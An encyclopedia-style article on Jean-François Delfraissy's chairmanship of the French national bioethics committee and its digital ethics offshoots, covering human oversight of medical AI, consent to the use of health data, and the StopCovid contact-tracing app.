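# Jean-François Delfraissy and the French national ethics committees on artificial intelligence

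## Delfraissy, the CCNE and the creation of a digital ethics committee

Jean-François Delfraissy, a French physician and immunologist, has chaired the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE) since January 2017. The CCNE is the national bioethics committee and advises France's government, parliament and public on ethical questions in medicine and the life sciences. Under Delfraissy, it began to address artificial intelligence, first in health and then more widely. From 2019 it hosted a pilot committee on the ethics of digital technology, the Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN). A permanent body, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN), replaced the pilot in 2024.

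Delfraissy came to this work from infectious disease. He ran a department at Bicêtre hospital, near Paris, and treated patients with HIV for about twenty-five years. From 2005 to 2017 he directed the ANRS, the French agency for research on AIDS and viral hepatitis, and he also coordinated the government's response to Ebola. President François Hollande appointed him to the CCNE at the end of 2016 for two years. Emmanuel Macron renewed his appointment in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and for much of that time Delfraissy also chaired the government's scientific council on Covid-19. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires sociales* (2021) records a hearing in which he told deputies that he had accepted the CCNE post to have time to think after a life spent in action.

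### How the CCNE reaches an opinion

President François Mitterrand founded the CCNE in 1983, after the birth of Amandine, the first French baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. The CCNE was the first national committee of its kind. Its members are volunteers, and many authorities choose them. The CCNE's *Rapport d’activité 2021 2022* (2023) lists 45 members besides the president as of 1 January 2023. The President of the Republic picks the committee's president and five members from the main philosophical and spiritual traditions. The Prime Minister and other ministers choose people for their competence in ethical questions, and research bodies such as the CNRS and the Institut Pasteur send scientists and doctors. Two members of parliament and two senior judges also sit on the committee. Since the bioethics law of 2 August 2021, six seats have gone to associations of patients, families,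 disabled people and defenders of rights.

Work begins with a referral (*saisine*) from the President of the Republic, the president of either chamber, a minister, a university, or a public body or foundation active in research or health. The committee can also decide on its own to take up a question raised by a member or a citizen. A technical section of twelve members checks that the question lies within the committee's field and decides, with the committee's president, whether it needs a letter, a short reply or a working group. A working group hears outside experts and drafts a text; the group on end-of-life care held 55 meetings and hearings. The technical section then judges whether the draft is ready for the plenary, which normally meets once a month and needs half its members for a quorum. If the president calls a vote, the text passes with a majority of those present. Members who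 disagree can attach a dissenting position. The adopted text is a numbered opinion (*avis*).

The CCNE's opinions are not binding, because the law gives the committee a duty to advise but no power to decide. At his 2023 hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires sociales* (2023), Delfraissy said this advisory role helps keep the CCNE independent, as do its freedom to choose its own subjects and its mix of disciplines. He said that Parliament defines what may and must be done. The effect of the opinions therefore varies a good deal. By his account, those on ageing and on access to new treatments passed almost unnoticed, while the 2022 opinion on the end of life, which called for a national debate, led to a citizens' convention.

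Some deputies doubt the CCNE's independence. In 2021, Thibault Bazin asked how far anyone could trust it when the executive names so many members, either directly or through the heads of public bodies whom it also appoints. Delfraissy answered that doctors are independent by nature and that a group builds its independence over time, which barely addressed the question about appointments. The rules provide firmer safeguards, since members do not have to justify their positions to the authority that chose them, and a public transparency authority checks their declarations of interests. But the rules don't prevent delays in appointing members. The CCNE reports that late appointments during the 2021 and 2022 renewals left its plenary incomplete for months, during which it could adopt no opinions.

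A committee's opinion is also distinct from its president's personal views, including what he says at a hearing or writes in a foreword. Delfraissy described himself to the Assemblée nationale as a conductor, with the decisions left to the plenary. When the CCNE prepared Opinion 129, adopted in September 2018 as its contribution to the revision of the bioethics law, members disagreed about whether the committee should take positions at all. Delfraissy was among those who wanted to give lawmakers a kind of compass, and that side prevailed, though not on every subject. Two members attached a dissent on opening assisted reproduction to single women and female couples.

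### Inside, beside or apart

By 2018 the CCNE knew too little about AI, with only three specialists among its members. It set up a working group, whose report on digital technology and health guided the relevant part of Opinion 129 and was then published that November. In the same opinion, the CCNE offered to help set up a committee for all digital questions, not just those related to health.

Deciding where to put such a committee was harder. It could be part of the CCNE, a sister committee with its own members and a shared administration, or a body with no tie to the CCNE.

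One argument for bringing digital ethics inside the CCNE is the committee's experience, since it had just run a national consultation on bioethics and was used to hearing opposed views and working across disciplines. Another is that the subjects overlap. Delfraissy made this point about the bioethics law in a January 2019 hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires sociales* (2019). He argued that cheap genome sequencing and large databases together let people trace their biological origins, so a legislator who treats each subject alone will miss the question. The same reasoning favours a single committee. In 2021, the deputy Philippe Vigier warned Delfraissy more bluntly that parallel roads never cross and that a separate entity might feel released from any collective responsibility.

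The CCNE's field was health, but a digital ethics committee would also have to deal with transport and finance. The members were very divided in 2019. Delfraissy reported that they were reluctant mainly because everything brought before the CCNE concerned human beings and the protection of the most fragile, and these questions were not in the foreground of digital debates. This objection looks weak in hindsight, because the first three subjects the government gave the pilot committee (automated vehicles, chatbots and medical diagnosis) all concern what a machine may do to or for a person who depends on it.

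In 2021 Delfraissy described a reorganised CCNE with vertical pillars for health, digital technology and perhaps the environment. He found the plan attractive, if a little "Stakhanovite", after the Soviet cult of overwork. But he asked in whose name one structure would hold the power to say what should be done in ethics, and he feared that it would become "a sort of ethics agency". He said the CCNE had to remain deeply autonomous from successive governments. Adding pillars would not obviously reduce that autonomy, since the enlarged body would still only advise. His fear makes more sense as a concern about reputation, because a single committee that pronounces on everything starts to look like an authority, whatever its legal powers.

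Nobody at these hearings argued for a body with no tie to the CCNE, but France had already tried something close to it. In 2012 the CNRS and Inria, the national institute for computer science, created a joint ethics commission called CERNA within an alliance of public research organisations. Max Dauchet, who chaired it for six years, describes its history in *Pour une éthique du numérique*, a book by members of the pilot committee, edited by Germain, Kirchner and Tessier (2022). CERNA copied its mission from the CCNE, but at first it struggled to produce opinions because its subjects had a smaller audience and were less clearly defined than they are now. Innovations were also leaving the laboratory so quickly that a commission for researchers was too narrow. Dauchet concluded that public debate on digital technology needs coordination as visible and legitimate as the CCNE's is for the life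 sciences. A new body with no tie to the CCNE would have had to build that visibility and legitimacy from scratch.

Another candidate was the CNIL, France's data protection authority. Delfraissy ruled it out in 2019, arguing that its job was governance and setting norms rather than ethics. The division makes sense, because a regulator that also gave ethical advice would be commenting on rules it enforces, and people who disagreed with the advice might reasonably wonder whether they were free to ignore it.

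The subject itself is a reason for a separate committee. In their manifesto, the pilot committee's members insisted that digital ethics has its own character as well as a universal scope, and that a future committee's independence would be essential. A sister committee partly meets these concerns. In 2021 Delfraissy outlined a "digital CCNE" beside a "health CCNE", clearly distinct but with the same administration and rapporteurs. He thought the new committee should start at a comparably high level to the original, which a President of the Republic had created.

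The drawback of having two committees is that their remits overlap, and the 2021 bioethics law increased this overlap. The law extended the CCNE's remit to the health consequences of advances in any other field. The CCNE gives artificial intelligence as an example, so a diagnostic algorithm falls within both committees' remits.

Delfraissy never publicly campaigned for one of these designs. In January 2019 he told the Assemblée nationale that he did not know which position to adopt, and that the CCNE had settled on a compromise in which it would help build a digital committee and host it temporarily. In March 2021 he presented both the pillars and the sister committee and said that he did not have the solution. His foreword to the volume of Germain and colleagues, written at the end of 2021, is warmer. He calls the pilot's opinions "precious" and takes them as proof that such a body is needed,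 but does not say where it should sit.

By May 2023 the government had chosen the sister committee. Delfraissy said that a single large committee with several pillars had seemed too cumbersome because creating it would have required a law. He did not mention his earlier worry about an ethics agency. He described the sister committee as the arrangement "in a first phase", which leaves a later merger open.

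### From pilot to permanent committee

In a mission letter of 15 July 2019, Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Delfraissy to set up a pilot committee under the CCNE. The committee was to write on the ethical issues that digital science and its uses raise throughout society, help train and inform people about them, and prepare its permanent successor.

The CNPEN met for the first time in December 2019. Its director was Claude Kirchner, a computer scientist who had led Inria's early study of the question in 2010, and his deputy was Catherine Tessier. Its 26 members came from different backgrounds, and several, including Kirchner and Delfraissy, also belonged to the CCNE. It worked much like its host, the CCNE, with a monthly plenary and working groups, and could choose its own subjects. It also issued open calls for contributions, and the one on chatbots drew more than 120 replies.

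The pilot committee worked with few resources. It had two of the CCNE's eight offices at 66 rue de Bellechasse in Paris and the help of the CCNE's administrative staff. In 2022, the CCNE paid all of the pilot's expenses from its own budget of about €1.19 million. Inria lent the pilot one full-time drafter until the end of 2021, and the next did not start until late September 2022. Delfraissy told deputies in 2021 that the funding was rather small, "à la française".

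In May 2021 the pilot committee gave Delfraissy its proposal for a permanent committee on digital technology and artificial intelligence. The proposed programme covered algorithms in justice and government, social networks, remote work and teaching, cybersecurity, and interactions between brains and machines. The permanent committee would also respond quickly to current events and run working groups for two or three years, each on a single theme.

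The answer came almost two years later, in March 2023, when President Macron announced at the CCNE's fortieth anniversary that he would create the committee. Two months later, Delfraissy told the Assemblée nationale that the committee would start work in the coming months and be the first of its kind in Europe. He gave the committee as one of his reasons for wanting another term.

It took much longer than that. The government created the CCNEN by decree 2024-463 on 23 May 2024. Kirchner was appointed president in February 2025, but the members were not appointed until September 2025, thirty months after Macron's announcement. For the last sixteen of those months, the committee existed in law but could not adopt opinions, because it adopts them in plenary and had no membership. The CCNE had faced the same problem for a few months at a time, when half its seats were vacant.

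The new committee only partly matches what Delfraissy had asked for. It is permanent, as he wanted, and has the separate membership and shared administration he outlined in 2021. It also kept Kirchner, who had built the pilot. But it rests on a decree, which a government can amend or repeal on its own authority, whereas Delfraissy had told deputies in 2021 that parliament would have to be involved. The CCNE's mission, by contrast, is set out in statute.

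Avoiding a law did not save much time either, though a law might not have been quicker. In January 2019 Delfraissy hoped the new bioethics law would be adopted by the end of the year, but parliament did not pass it until August 2021.

### Shared staff and joint opinions

The two committees still share a building and an administration. Delfraissy said in 2023 that this was meant to encourage exchange on common subjects and keep their working practices close. It also saves money. The CCNE had five permanent staff at the time, and Delfraissy had been asking parliament since 2019 for two or three more posts, partly because of the digital work. The drawback is that the digital committee, whose founders placed great weight on independence, relied on the CCNE's budget, at least in the pilot years.

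When a subject falls within the remit of both committees, they can write a joint opinion, a method that dates from the pilot. The Prime Minister had sent the question of AI in medical diagnosis to the CNPEN alone, but it concerned bioethics as much as digital ethics, so members of the two committees worked on it together. Both plenaries approved the same text at the end of November 2022, and the committees published it on 10 January 2023. Because both committees must approve the text, each has a veto, and the opinion can be read as the position of both.

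The CCNE and the CCNEN issued a joint opinion in 2026 on brain-machine interfaces, which connect the brain to a computer to read or stimulate brain activity. Each committee had its own reasons to study them. The CCNE has a permanent working group on neuroscience. Delfraissy had told the Assemblée nationale in 2019 that neuroscience was one of the failures of the previous year's consultation, since hardly anyone outside a few learned societies had debated it, and he expected the field to "explode" in time for the next bioethics law. The pilot digital ethics committee had already included the topic in the programme it drew up in 2021. The CCNE noted in its activity report that techniques that act on particular neural circuits raise questions of freedom and autonomy, whether their purpose is treatment, enhancement or manipulation. A committee made up only of doctors and philosophers, or only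 of computer scientists, would have trouble judging both the software in such a device and the clinical need for it.

### The succession

In 2023, Macron sought to renew Delfraissy's term for three years. On 4 December 2026, the Élysée announced in *Proposition de nomination d’Hervé Chneiweiss comme président* (2026) that Macron intended, on the Prime Minister's proposal, to appoint Chneiweiss, a neurologist and neurobiologist, as president of the CCNE.

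Chneiweiss is still only the nominee, because Article 13 of the Constitution requires the competent committee of each chamber to give its view before the appointment. The Élysée has asked the presidents of the Assemblée nationale and the Senate to start this process. At Delfraissy's renewals, each committee questioned him in public and then voted by secret ballot, and officials counted the two ballots at the same time. The President of the Republic cannot make the appointment if the votes against reach three fifths of the votes cast across both committees, a threshold that is hard for opponents to reach. In 2021, during the pandemic, the Assemblée's committee backed Delfraissy by 16 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions, although several deputies openly criticised his two presidencies.

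As of 5 December 2026, the votes on Chneiweiss's nomination have not taken place, and the notice gives no date for the hearings. The nomination does not affect the CCNEN, which has its own president, Kirchner. In 2021, Delfraissy told deputies that he could imagine a woman as his successor, and not necessarily a doctor.

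## The human guarantee in medical AI

The human guarantee (*garantie humaine*) is the principle that people supervise AI systems used in health care and remain accountable for decisions made with them. It is the central idea in the CCNE's work on medical AI, but the phrase is used for at least three different arrangements.

Approval is the strictest form of human guarantee: a doctor looks at each result, and nothing happens to the patient until the doctor agrees. With audit, the system's decisions take effect at once and doctors check a selection afterwards. With liability, a named person or company is responsible for any harm, whether or not anyone looked at the decision. A hospital can have one of these without the others. For example, a manufacturer may be liable for a system that no doctor has ever checked. Approval takes a doctor's time for every patient, audit takes it for a few, and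 liability takes none until something goes wrong.

### From the 2018 consultation to Opinion 129

The CCNE included digital technology and AI in the 2018 États généraux de la bioéthique, the public consultation before the revision of the bioethics law. Earlier bioethics laws had not dealt with these subjects. Participants repeatedly raised the place of human beings in the health system. They feared a colder relationship between patients and carers, misuse of health data, and unequal access to care between regions and generations.

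The CCNE also drew on its working group on digital technology and health, which Claude Kirchner led with David Gruson, a former hospital director. Delfraissy had asked the group mainly to identify questions, but it made recommendations too.

Opinion 129, the CCNE's *Contribution du Comité consultatif national d’éthique à la révision de la loi* (2018), defines the human guarantee as human supervision of every use of digital technology in health. It adds a duty to let anyone reach, at any time, a human being who can give them all the information about their care. The CCNE wanted this principle written into law and suggested how to put it into practice. Doctors would regularly check the treatment options that algorithms propose, choosing some cases at random and others deliberately. A patient or a professional could ask for a second human opinion, if necessary from a remote specialist. The health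 professional would keep final control of the decision, in discussion with the patient.

The CCNE asked for audits and for doctors to keep final control. This is a looser requirement than approval, because a doctor can have the power to overrule a system without examining everything it produces. The CCNE dealt with liability separately and saw no urgent need for new compensation rules, because existing law on defective products and on damage caused by objects covered most cases. It thought any new scheme should be European.

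In the same opinion, the CCNE argued that the health system's underuse of digital tools already led to unethical situations on a large scale, and that regulation designed to block these tools would itself be unethical. It asked lawmakers for the greatest restraint and preferred soft law (non-binding guidance) under the general supervision of the health authority, the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS). The human guarantee was one of the few things it wanted in statute, because patients might lose much of their say in their own care when an algorithm proposes the decision, and because a model might not account for what is particular to one patient.

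In one of the opinion's cases, a doctor who uses a diagnostic system wonders whether anyone could blame them for considering things other than its recommendation. In another, a medical student wonders whether they will know enough to take over from the machine. The CCNE noted a consensus, at least in France, that a human should make the final decision, but asked whether doctors had the training to understand how a system reached its proposal. It described medical training as very poorly matched to the spread of digital tools. This is a serious gap in the guarantee, because doctors who cannot tell when a system is wrong have little real control over the decision.

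Delfraissy drew attention to people without access to the new technologies, whom he estimated at 20 to 22% of the French population, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le CCNE se méfie de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018). The CCNE pointed out that many of them are old, poor or migrants, who often need care most. The right to reach a human being may matter more to them than any check on an algorithm, because they can lose access to care before a system makes any recommendation about them.

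### What the 2021 law requires

Article 17 of the bioethics law of 2 August 2021 added article L. 4001-3 to the public health code. The new article does not use the words *garantie humaine*. It applies when a health professional decides to use a medical device for prevention, diagnosis or care, and the device's algorithm has learned from large amounts of data. It does not cover software that follows hand-written rules or programs that are not medical devices.

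The professional must make sure that the patient has been told about the use of the device and, where relevant, the resulting interpretation, though someone else, such as a hospital, can tell the patient. The health professionals concerned must also know that the system is in use, and must have access to the patient data it processed and to its results. The article does not specify who has to tell them. The system's designers must ensure that users can understand how it works. The health minister is to specify by order the devices concerned and how to use them, after consulting the HAS and the CNIL.

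These are mostly duties to inform. The article does not require regular checks on the algorithm's proposals, and it gives patients no right to a second human opinion or to reach a human being. Nor does it explicitly give the professional the final say. The CCNE had wanted patients to know in advance so that they could give free and informed consent. The article does not require separate consent to the algorithm, although the ordinary rules on consent to treatment still apply. It also does not address liability, but this follows the CCNE's advice.

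Any kind of supervision still requires people to be informed. A radiologist cannot correct a system without knowing that it is running, and a patient will not ask for a second opinion on an algorithm they have never heard of. But a hospital could fulfil every duty in the article without anyone checking whether the system's results were right. The article comes closest to a human guarantee in assuming that a health professional has decided to use the device.

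### The joint opinion on diagnosis

The two committees went further in November 2022, when each unanimously adopted their *Medical Diagnosis and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Opinion 141 for the CCNE and Opinion 4 for the CNPEN. It covers only systems meant to improve doctors' technical performance in diagnosis.

The committees based their case for medical AI on its results, particularly in imaging. They also considered its use in directing patients to the right care, handling life-threatening emergencies and monitoring people at home. They concluded that health care teams and patients should not forgo the benefits. But they treated separating promises from facts as a first ethical task, and cited IBM's Watson Health as a warning. IBM had promised that it would diagnose some cancers more reliably than doctors, but the programme fell short and IBM sold it in 2022.

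The committees gave two reasons for keeping a human in control. The first is that the systems produce probabilities and make mistakes, so users need ways to keep a critical distance from the results. The second, which draws on work by Bonnet and Atlan, is that doctors combine two ways of thinking: a global one, which includes experience, intuition and discussion with colleagues, and a step-by-step or probabilistic one, which misses what is specific to the case. A diagnostic system has only the step-by-step kind.

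This second argument has held up less well. It suits a program that classifies a single image, but a system that can read a patient's whole file and ask questions takes in much more of the context. The argument from error does not depend on how much context the system can consider, and it holds as long as the mistakes are serious enough to justify a doctor's time.

CCNE and CNPEN made sixteen recommendations and added seven warning points about ethical tensions that may arise as the systems spread. They wanted every diagnostic system to be under human control, its results to be explainable, and care to come before organisational, economic or managerial interests. They also discussed abnormalities that a system detects by chance, and portable devices that give people medical advice with no professional involved.

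Of the committees' demands, the call for evidence has the largest practical consequences. To sell a medical device in Europe, a manufacturer needs the CE marking, which certifies that the device meets the legal requirements. The committees saw this check as a way to establish that a system is not harmful, and they wanted it improved. They also wanted an evaluation of clinical effectiveness to show that the system helps patients. A harmless but useless system could pass the CE check but would fail this evaluation. A doctor's supervision cannot replace this evidence, because a doctor who sees patients one at a time is unlikely to notice that a system brings no benefit overall.

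The committees' opinion also describes a chain of responsibility that extends beyond the doctor. It runs from the designer through the evaluator and the certifier to the user, and more generally to the politicians who make the rules. Of everyone in this chain, the doctor often has the least influence over how the system was built.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah and mammograms in Sweden

A pilot in Utah moves in stages from physician approval to physician audit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of products applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

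From the 101st patient onwards, a prescription can take effect before any doctor has seen it. This arrangement keeps the regular checks but is incompatible with the final control that the CCNE asked for in Opinion 129. It would also fit badly with French law, which requires the professional who decides to use the device to inform the patient, since it is hard to say who that professional would be for the 600th patient.

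The safety of the arrangement depends on what the early stages can reveal. Suppose the physicians catch every mistake and find none in the first 100 prescriptions. A system that makes a mistake 3% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing that result, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.05. After 500 prescriptions without a mistake, the same reasoning rules out error rates above about 0.6%. That may well be good enough for acne creams, where most mistakes are mild and a doctor can stop the treatment, but it would be far too weak for a drug that kills one patient in a thousand when wrongly prescribed.

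If the physician picks the weekly sample at random, most cases will be ordinary, and the sample will seldom include the patients most at risk, such as pregnant women, for whom some acne creams are unsuitable. This is a good reason for checks to be targeted as well as random, as the CCNE requests.

The Swedish mammography trial, which followed about 106,000 women, tested a system that radiologists used themselves. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, but the difference was not statistically significant.

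This trial is much closer to the clinical evaluation that the committees wanted in 2022. It also supports the CCNE's argument that refusing to use these tools has ethical drawbacks. The radiologists using AI found more cancers, and interim results had shown a 44% reduction in their reading workload. The amount of human attention a system receives is therefore a poor measure of its safety. But the trial compared radiologists with and without AI, and had no group in which the AI worked alone. It cannot show how much the radiologists contributed, or whether they would still contribute if an employer made them read much faster.

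### When approval becomes a signature

Gènéthique's *IA en santé* (2026) reports that the UFML-S, a French union of doctors in private practice, has attacked the British group Health Hero over what the company presents as the medicine of tomorrow. In the article's headline, the patient becomes a line of code "and the doctor a signature". The union's complaint centres on the speed of review, and the disputed figure is 50 patients an hour, or 72 seconds each.

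The objection is strong because the decay can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. When a system is usually right, a doctor who checks it carefully will usually find no error, and other patients are waiting. Disagreeing with the system takes longer than agreeing and may require a written justification. It may also feel riskier, as the hypothetical doctor in Opinion 129 already feared, because a doctor who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong has to explain why. Over time, approval can become automatic while the record still shows that a human approved every decision. The doctor is then liable but has little real control, which is arguably worse for both doctor and patient than an openly automated system whose manufacturer is liable.

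Delfraissy is more hopeful. At a hearing on 24 June 2026, which the Assemblée nationale published, he told deputies that good use of digital technology would give doctors back precious time for humanity and listening. This could happen, depending on who gets the time the software saves. A company paid for each consultation has an obvious reason to fill that time with more consultations. The joint opinion's rule that care comes before economic interests weighs against this, but the opinion is not binding.

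Audit is a better answer to the union's complaint, because it lets doctors spend longer on fewer cases. In an hour, a doctor can give 72 seconds to each of 50 patients, or 12 minutes to each of five. The longer review is more likely to find a subtle mistake, and if the doctor picks the five cases well, it can reveal a fault that affects many of the others. But no doctor reviews the other 45 cases, and an audit may find a mistake only after the harm is done. It therefore suits decisions that are easy to reverse, like most of those in Utah, much better than a cancer diagnosis.

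The CCNE's second opinion on request is also useful here because it brings in a doctor who did not sign the first decision and has less reason to defend it. But it helps only patients who know that an algorithm was involved and feel able to object. The patients least likely to ask are often those Delfraissy worried about in 2018.

At the same hearing, Delfraissy questioned whether medical studies still need to be so long. He suggested shorter initial training, with more specialisation later, because doctors will rely on the new tools. This was his own view, which the CCNE had not adopted. A shorter course could work if it taught students to recognise a system's failures. But if it removed the knowledge doctors need to disagree with the system, it would weaken the human guarantee and justify the worry of the medical student in Opinion 129.

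### The 2026 consultation and Opinion 153

The demand for human control persisted at the États généraux of 2026. The CCNE's *Publication du rapport de synthèse* (2026) counts 330 events with 20,000 participants, as well as 118 national hearings. Participants generally welcomed AI in health, particularly for diagnosis and support for medical decisions. They accepted it on condition that humans stay in control, that the care relationship is preserved and that machines do not replace professionals. They also worried about hacking, the commercial use of their data and dependence on private technology companies.

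They thought that the complexity and opacity of AI systems weaken free and informed consent, and that consent needs rethinking so that it does not become a formality. This closely resembles the union's complaint, because a patient who ticks a box about an algorithm they do not understand is in much the same position as a doctor who signs its result after 72 seconds.

These views are limited evidence of public opinion because the participants were not a representative sample. The consultation also had a citizens' committee of thirty members drawn by lot, but its two subjects were genetic tests and appropriate care, not AI. In his foreword to the CCNE's *Rapport de synthèse* (2026), Delfraissy explained that the report was not an official position of the CCNE. He added his own general warning that knowing how to do something does not mean having to do it, and that people sometimes overestimate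 technological innovations.

The committee gave its own position in Opinion 153, published in December 2026 and intended as a "compass" for the next bioethics law. Its announcement, *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026*, lists digital tools and AI among the factors that influence the health of present and future generations, alongside climate, the environment and food. The committee argues that ethics requires assessing the risks of these factors and having strategies for prevention, in which France has so far invested little.

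This approach is broader than that of 2018. The human guarantee was designed for a doctor using an AI system with a patient, whereas prevention also has to address AI's effects on people's health outside medical care. The two approaches need different instruments, because a doctor can overrule a diagnosis but not a technology's effects on a whole population.

France has moved towards governing the use of AI in care through soft law, as the CCNE recommended in Opinion 129. The HAS and the CNIL published a guide in November 2026. A guide can specify in more detail than a statute who should check what, and the authorities can revise it more quickly as the systems change. But it cannot by itself create the rights to a second opinion and to human contact that the CCNE wanted in 2018 and that are missing from article L. 4001-3.

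The next test of the human guarantee in France may be a tool that patients use without a doctor. What's Up Doc's *Doctolib lance un assistant IA pour les patients* (2026) reports that Doctolib, best known for online medical appointment booking, plans to launch an AI health assistant in the coming months that will answer patients' questions directly. The UFML-S fears that such tools will gradually replace doctors. If a patient consults the assistant alone, no health professional has decided to use it, so the duty to inform the patient under article L. 4001-3 would not clearly apply. No doctor would approve each answer either, so supervision would have to come from audits of the conversations and from the company's own liability.

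## Consent and delegation in health data, contact tracing and automated driving

In the committees' work on digital technology, consent is a person's agreement to what others do with their data. Delegation means handing an action to a machine while someone stays responsible for it. Both ideas come from relations between people, such as a patient agreeing to an operation or a manager giving a task to a colleague. They fit less well when hospital records may be used for research that nobody has planned yet, or when a car drives without a driver.

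### Consent to uses nobody has planned

In January 2017 the health minister, Marisol Touraine, asked the CCNE how doctors and researchers should inform patients and obtain their consent when health data end up in very large datasets. The CCNE answered in Opinion 130, *Données massives et santé* (2019).

In the usual model of consent, a researcher explains the purpose and duration of a single project, and a person agrees to provide the data it needs. The CCNE saw several reasons why this model fails with big data. Anyone who holds digital data can copy and reuse them indefinitely, often for purposes that nobody had in mind at the start. Algorithms also search for correlations without a prior hypothesis, so even the researchers can't say in advance which data they will combine or what they will find. The person who consents knows much less than the organisation that asks, and may have to agree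 to get a service. Even an honest explanation of the algorithm might not help, because deep learning gives results that its own programmers struggle to explain.

It is also no longer clear which data concern health. In one of the CCNE's examples, location data show that someone often visits a specialised clinic, and card payments show that they keep buying certain products. Together, these data reveal an illness and perhaps its treatment. The person may have accepted both kinds of tracking without agreeing to disclose the illness.

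Anonymising the data looks like an easy way out, but the CCNE doubted that it was. Nobody can rule out that someone will later re-identify the people concerned, and deleting the identifying details also deletes much of what makes the data useful. It discussed four other forms of consent for research:

- Broad consent covers a field of research instead of one project. A governance committee then controls access to the data, as at UK Biobank, a large British health database.
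- Tiered consent lets people choose, for example allowing research on heart disease but not on cancer.
- Dynamic consent uses a website that tells people about new projects and lets them change their answer.
- Presumed consent, or opt-out, allows the use of the data unless the person refuses.

The CCNE wanted the form of consent to suit the research, rather than choosing one form, and called for more thought about what people consent to and how. This is a modest result after more than two years. It was firmer on genomic data, where it wanted to keep express consent, partly because a genome also reveals things about relatives.

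The opinion mainly proposed relying less on permission beforehand and more on checks afterwards. People would have a right to clear and accurate information about what happens to their data, even where the law does not require their consent. Researchers would have to show that their project could improve health knowledge, report on its progress to participants, and keep the data secure and traceable. Independent bodies would check the data and methods behind algorithms used in care, which extends the human guarantee from the doctor's decision to the data the system learned from. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that Delfraissy, presenting the opinion, said humans must and can stay in control.

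The CCNE also considered a more collective view. Because one person's data can reveal something about another, some scholars want to treat health data as a common good and let the general interest override individual refusals. The CCNE gave this view some weight without adopting it. It suggested, for example, that withdrawing data without a legitimate reason could be unethical, because research becomes biased when certain groups leave. The statistical point is correct, but the suggestion is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion, which bases broad consent on trust, because people are more likely to trust a database that they can leave.

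Broad consent can also cover uses that participants would hardly expect. The CCNE cited 23andMe, a genetic testing company that sold the data of its five million customers to the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline. 23andMe defended the sale by saying that 80% of them had agreed to medical research.

### What the 2023 opinion added

In February 2023, the CCNE and the pilot digital committee (CNPEN) adopted a joint opinion, *Plateformes de données de santé*, on their own initiative. A health data platform is a public or private infrastructure that gives access to health data and tools to process them. France had created a national one, the Health Data Hub, in 2019, under a new law. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that Delfraissy had expected this law to take Opinion 130 into account.

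The joint opinion limits what consent can authorise. The committees held that health data are attributes of persons, not goods, and that nobody may trade in them unless they are anonymous. They added that no anonymisation process is currently certified. Together, these statements come close to banning the sale of health data, and would rule out a deal like 23andMe's even if every customer had consented.

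The committees also went further than the CCNE had in 2019 by calling dynamic consent necessary, since platforms will use data for purposes other than the original one. People could agree to types of project, Le Quotidien du Médecin reports, and trained helpers would assist those who find digital tools difficult. But the committees accepted opt-out too, provided patients have enough information. These positions are in tension because dynamic consent requires people to keep returning to a website, while opt-out relies on most people doing nothing.

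The committees noted that, in many surveys, the public shows little interest in these questions unless patient associations raise them. This suggests that, under dynamic consent, most participants would never change the choices they made on the first day. The committees' proposal to give citizens a part in running the platforms, through associations, is more realistic, since a few representatives can follow projects that millions of people will not. But patient associations may want more research than the healthy people whose data is used.

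Individual consent also does little to protect groups. A patient can agree to the use of their own data and still have no say over a finding that stigmatises everyone of the same origin. The CCNE addressed this problem in Opinion 151. A notice from the Paris public hospitals, AP-HP's *Tenir compte des origines des patients dans les données de santé* (2026), lists the dangers as profiling, stigma and reducing people to some of their characteristics. Leaving origins out also has drawbacks. Opinion 130 had already reported that 79% of participants in genetic studies were of European descent, which makes the results less reliable for everyone else.

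This work has had little visible effect so far. In the CCNE's *Rapport d'activité 2023-2024*, Delfraissy names the opinions he thinks changed the law or public debate, and those that had a delayed effect. Neither opinion on health data is among them.

### StopCovid and TousAntiCovid

The pilot committee had existed for about three months when France went into lockdown in March 2020. It responded with short bulletins, which it could produce faster than full opinions. A bulletin in April dealt with digital tools in the epidemic, and another in May dealt with tools for leaving lockdown. The committee accepted a contact-tracing app provided that people used it voluntarily and for a limited time, the government was open about how it worked, and nobody suffered for refusing it.

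The government launched StopCovid on 2 June 2020. Phones with the app exchanged temporary identifiers over Bluetooth and recorded the identifiers of phones that stayed within about a metre for at least 15 minutes. A user who tested positive received a code and could then send the recorded identifiers to a central server. The other phones regularly checked whether their own identifiers were on the server's list. If they were, the app warned the phone's owner without naming the infected person.

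On paper, StopCovid met the committee's conditions quite well. People chose whether to install it, whether to switch it on and whether to report a positive test, and refusing carried no penalty. The app kept contacts for 15 days. The decree behind it let the system run until six months after the state of health emergency ended, but the government weakened that limit by declaring a new emergency that October. Transparency was also imperfect. Inria, which led the project, published much of the code, but in July the CNIL found that the first version sent the server a user's whole contact history rather than only close, long contacts.

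Hardly anyone used the app. After three weeks, Cédric O, the junior minister for digital affairs, announced that 1.9 million people had downloaded it, 68 had reported a positive test, and 14 had received a warning. There were so few warnings largely because an encounter counts only if both people have the app. About 2.8% of France's 67 million people had downloaded it, so if people met at random, both would have it in roughly one encounter in 1,250. This is an overestimate, since many people who download an app never switch it on.

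Each refusal to use the contact-tracing app was legitimate, but together the refusals made it nearly useless to those who had accepted it, which is an awkward result for voluntary consent. The case also supports the view, discussed in Opinion 130, that some data belong to relations between people, because a user who uploaded a list of contacts was also sharing information about others.

In October 2020 the government replaced StopCovid with TousAntiCovid, which kept the same tracing system and added news about the epidemic and the forms people needed to leave home. Downloads passed ten million by the end of the year, and the app had sent tens of thousands of warnings by early 2021. With ten million users, the same calculation gives one encounter in 45, which is much better, but the app would still miss almost all encounters.

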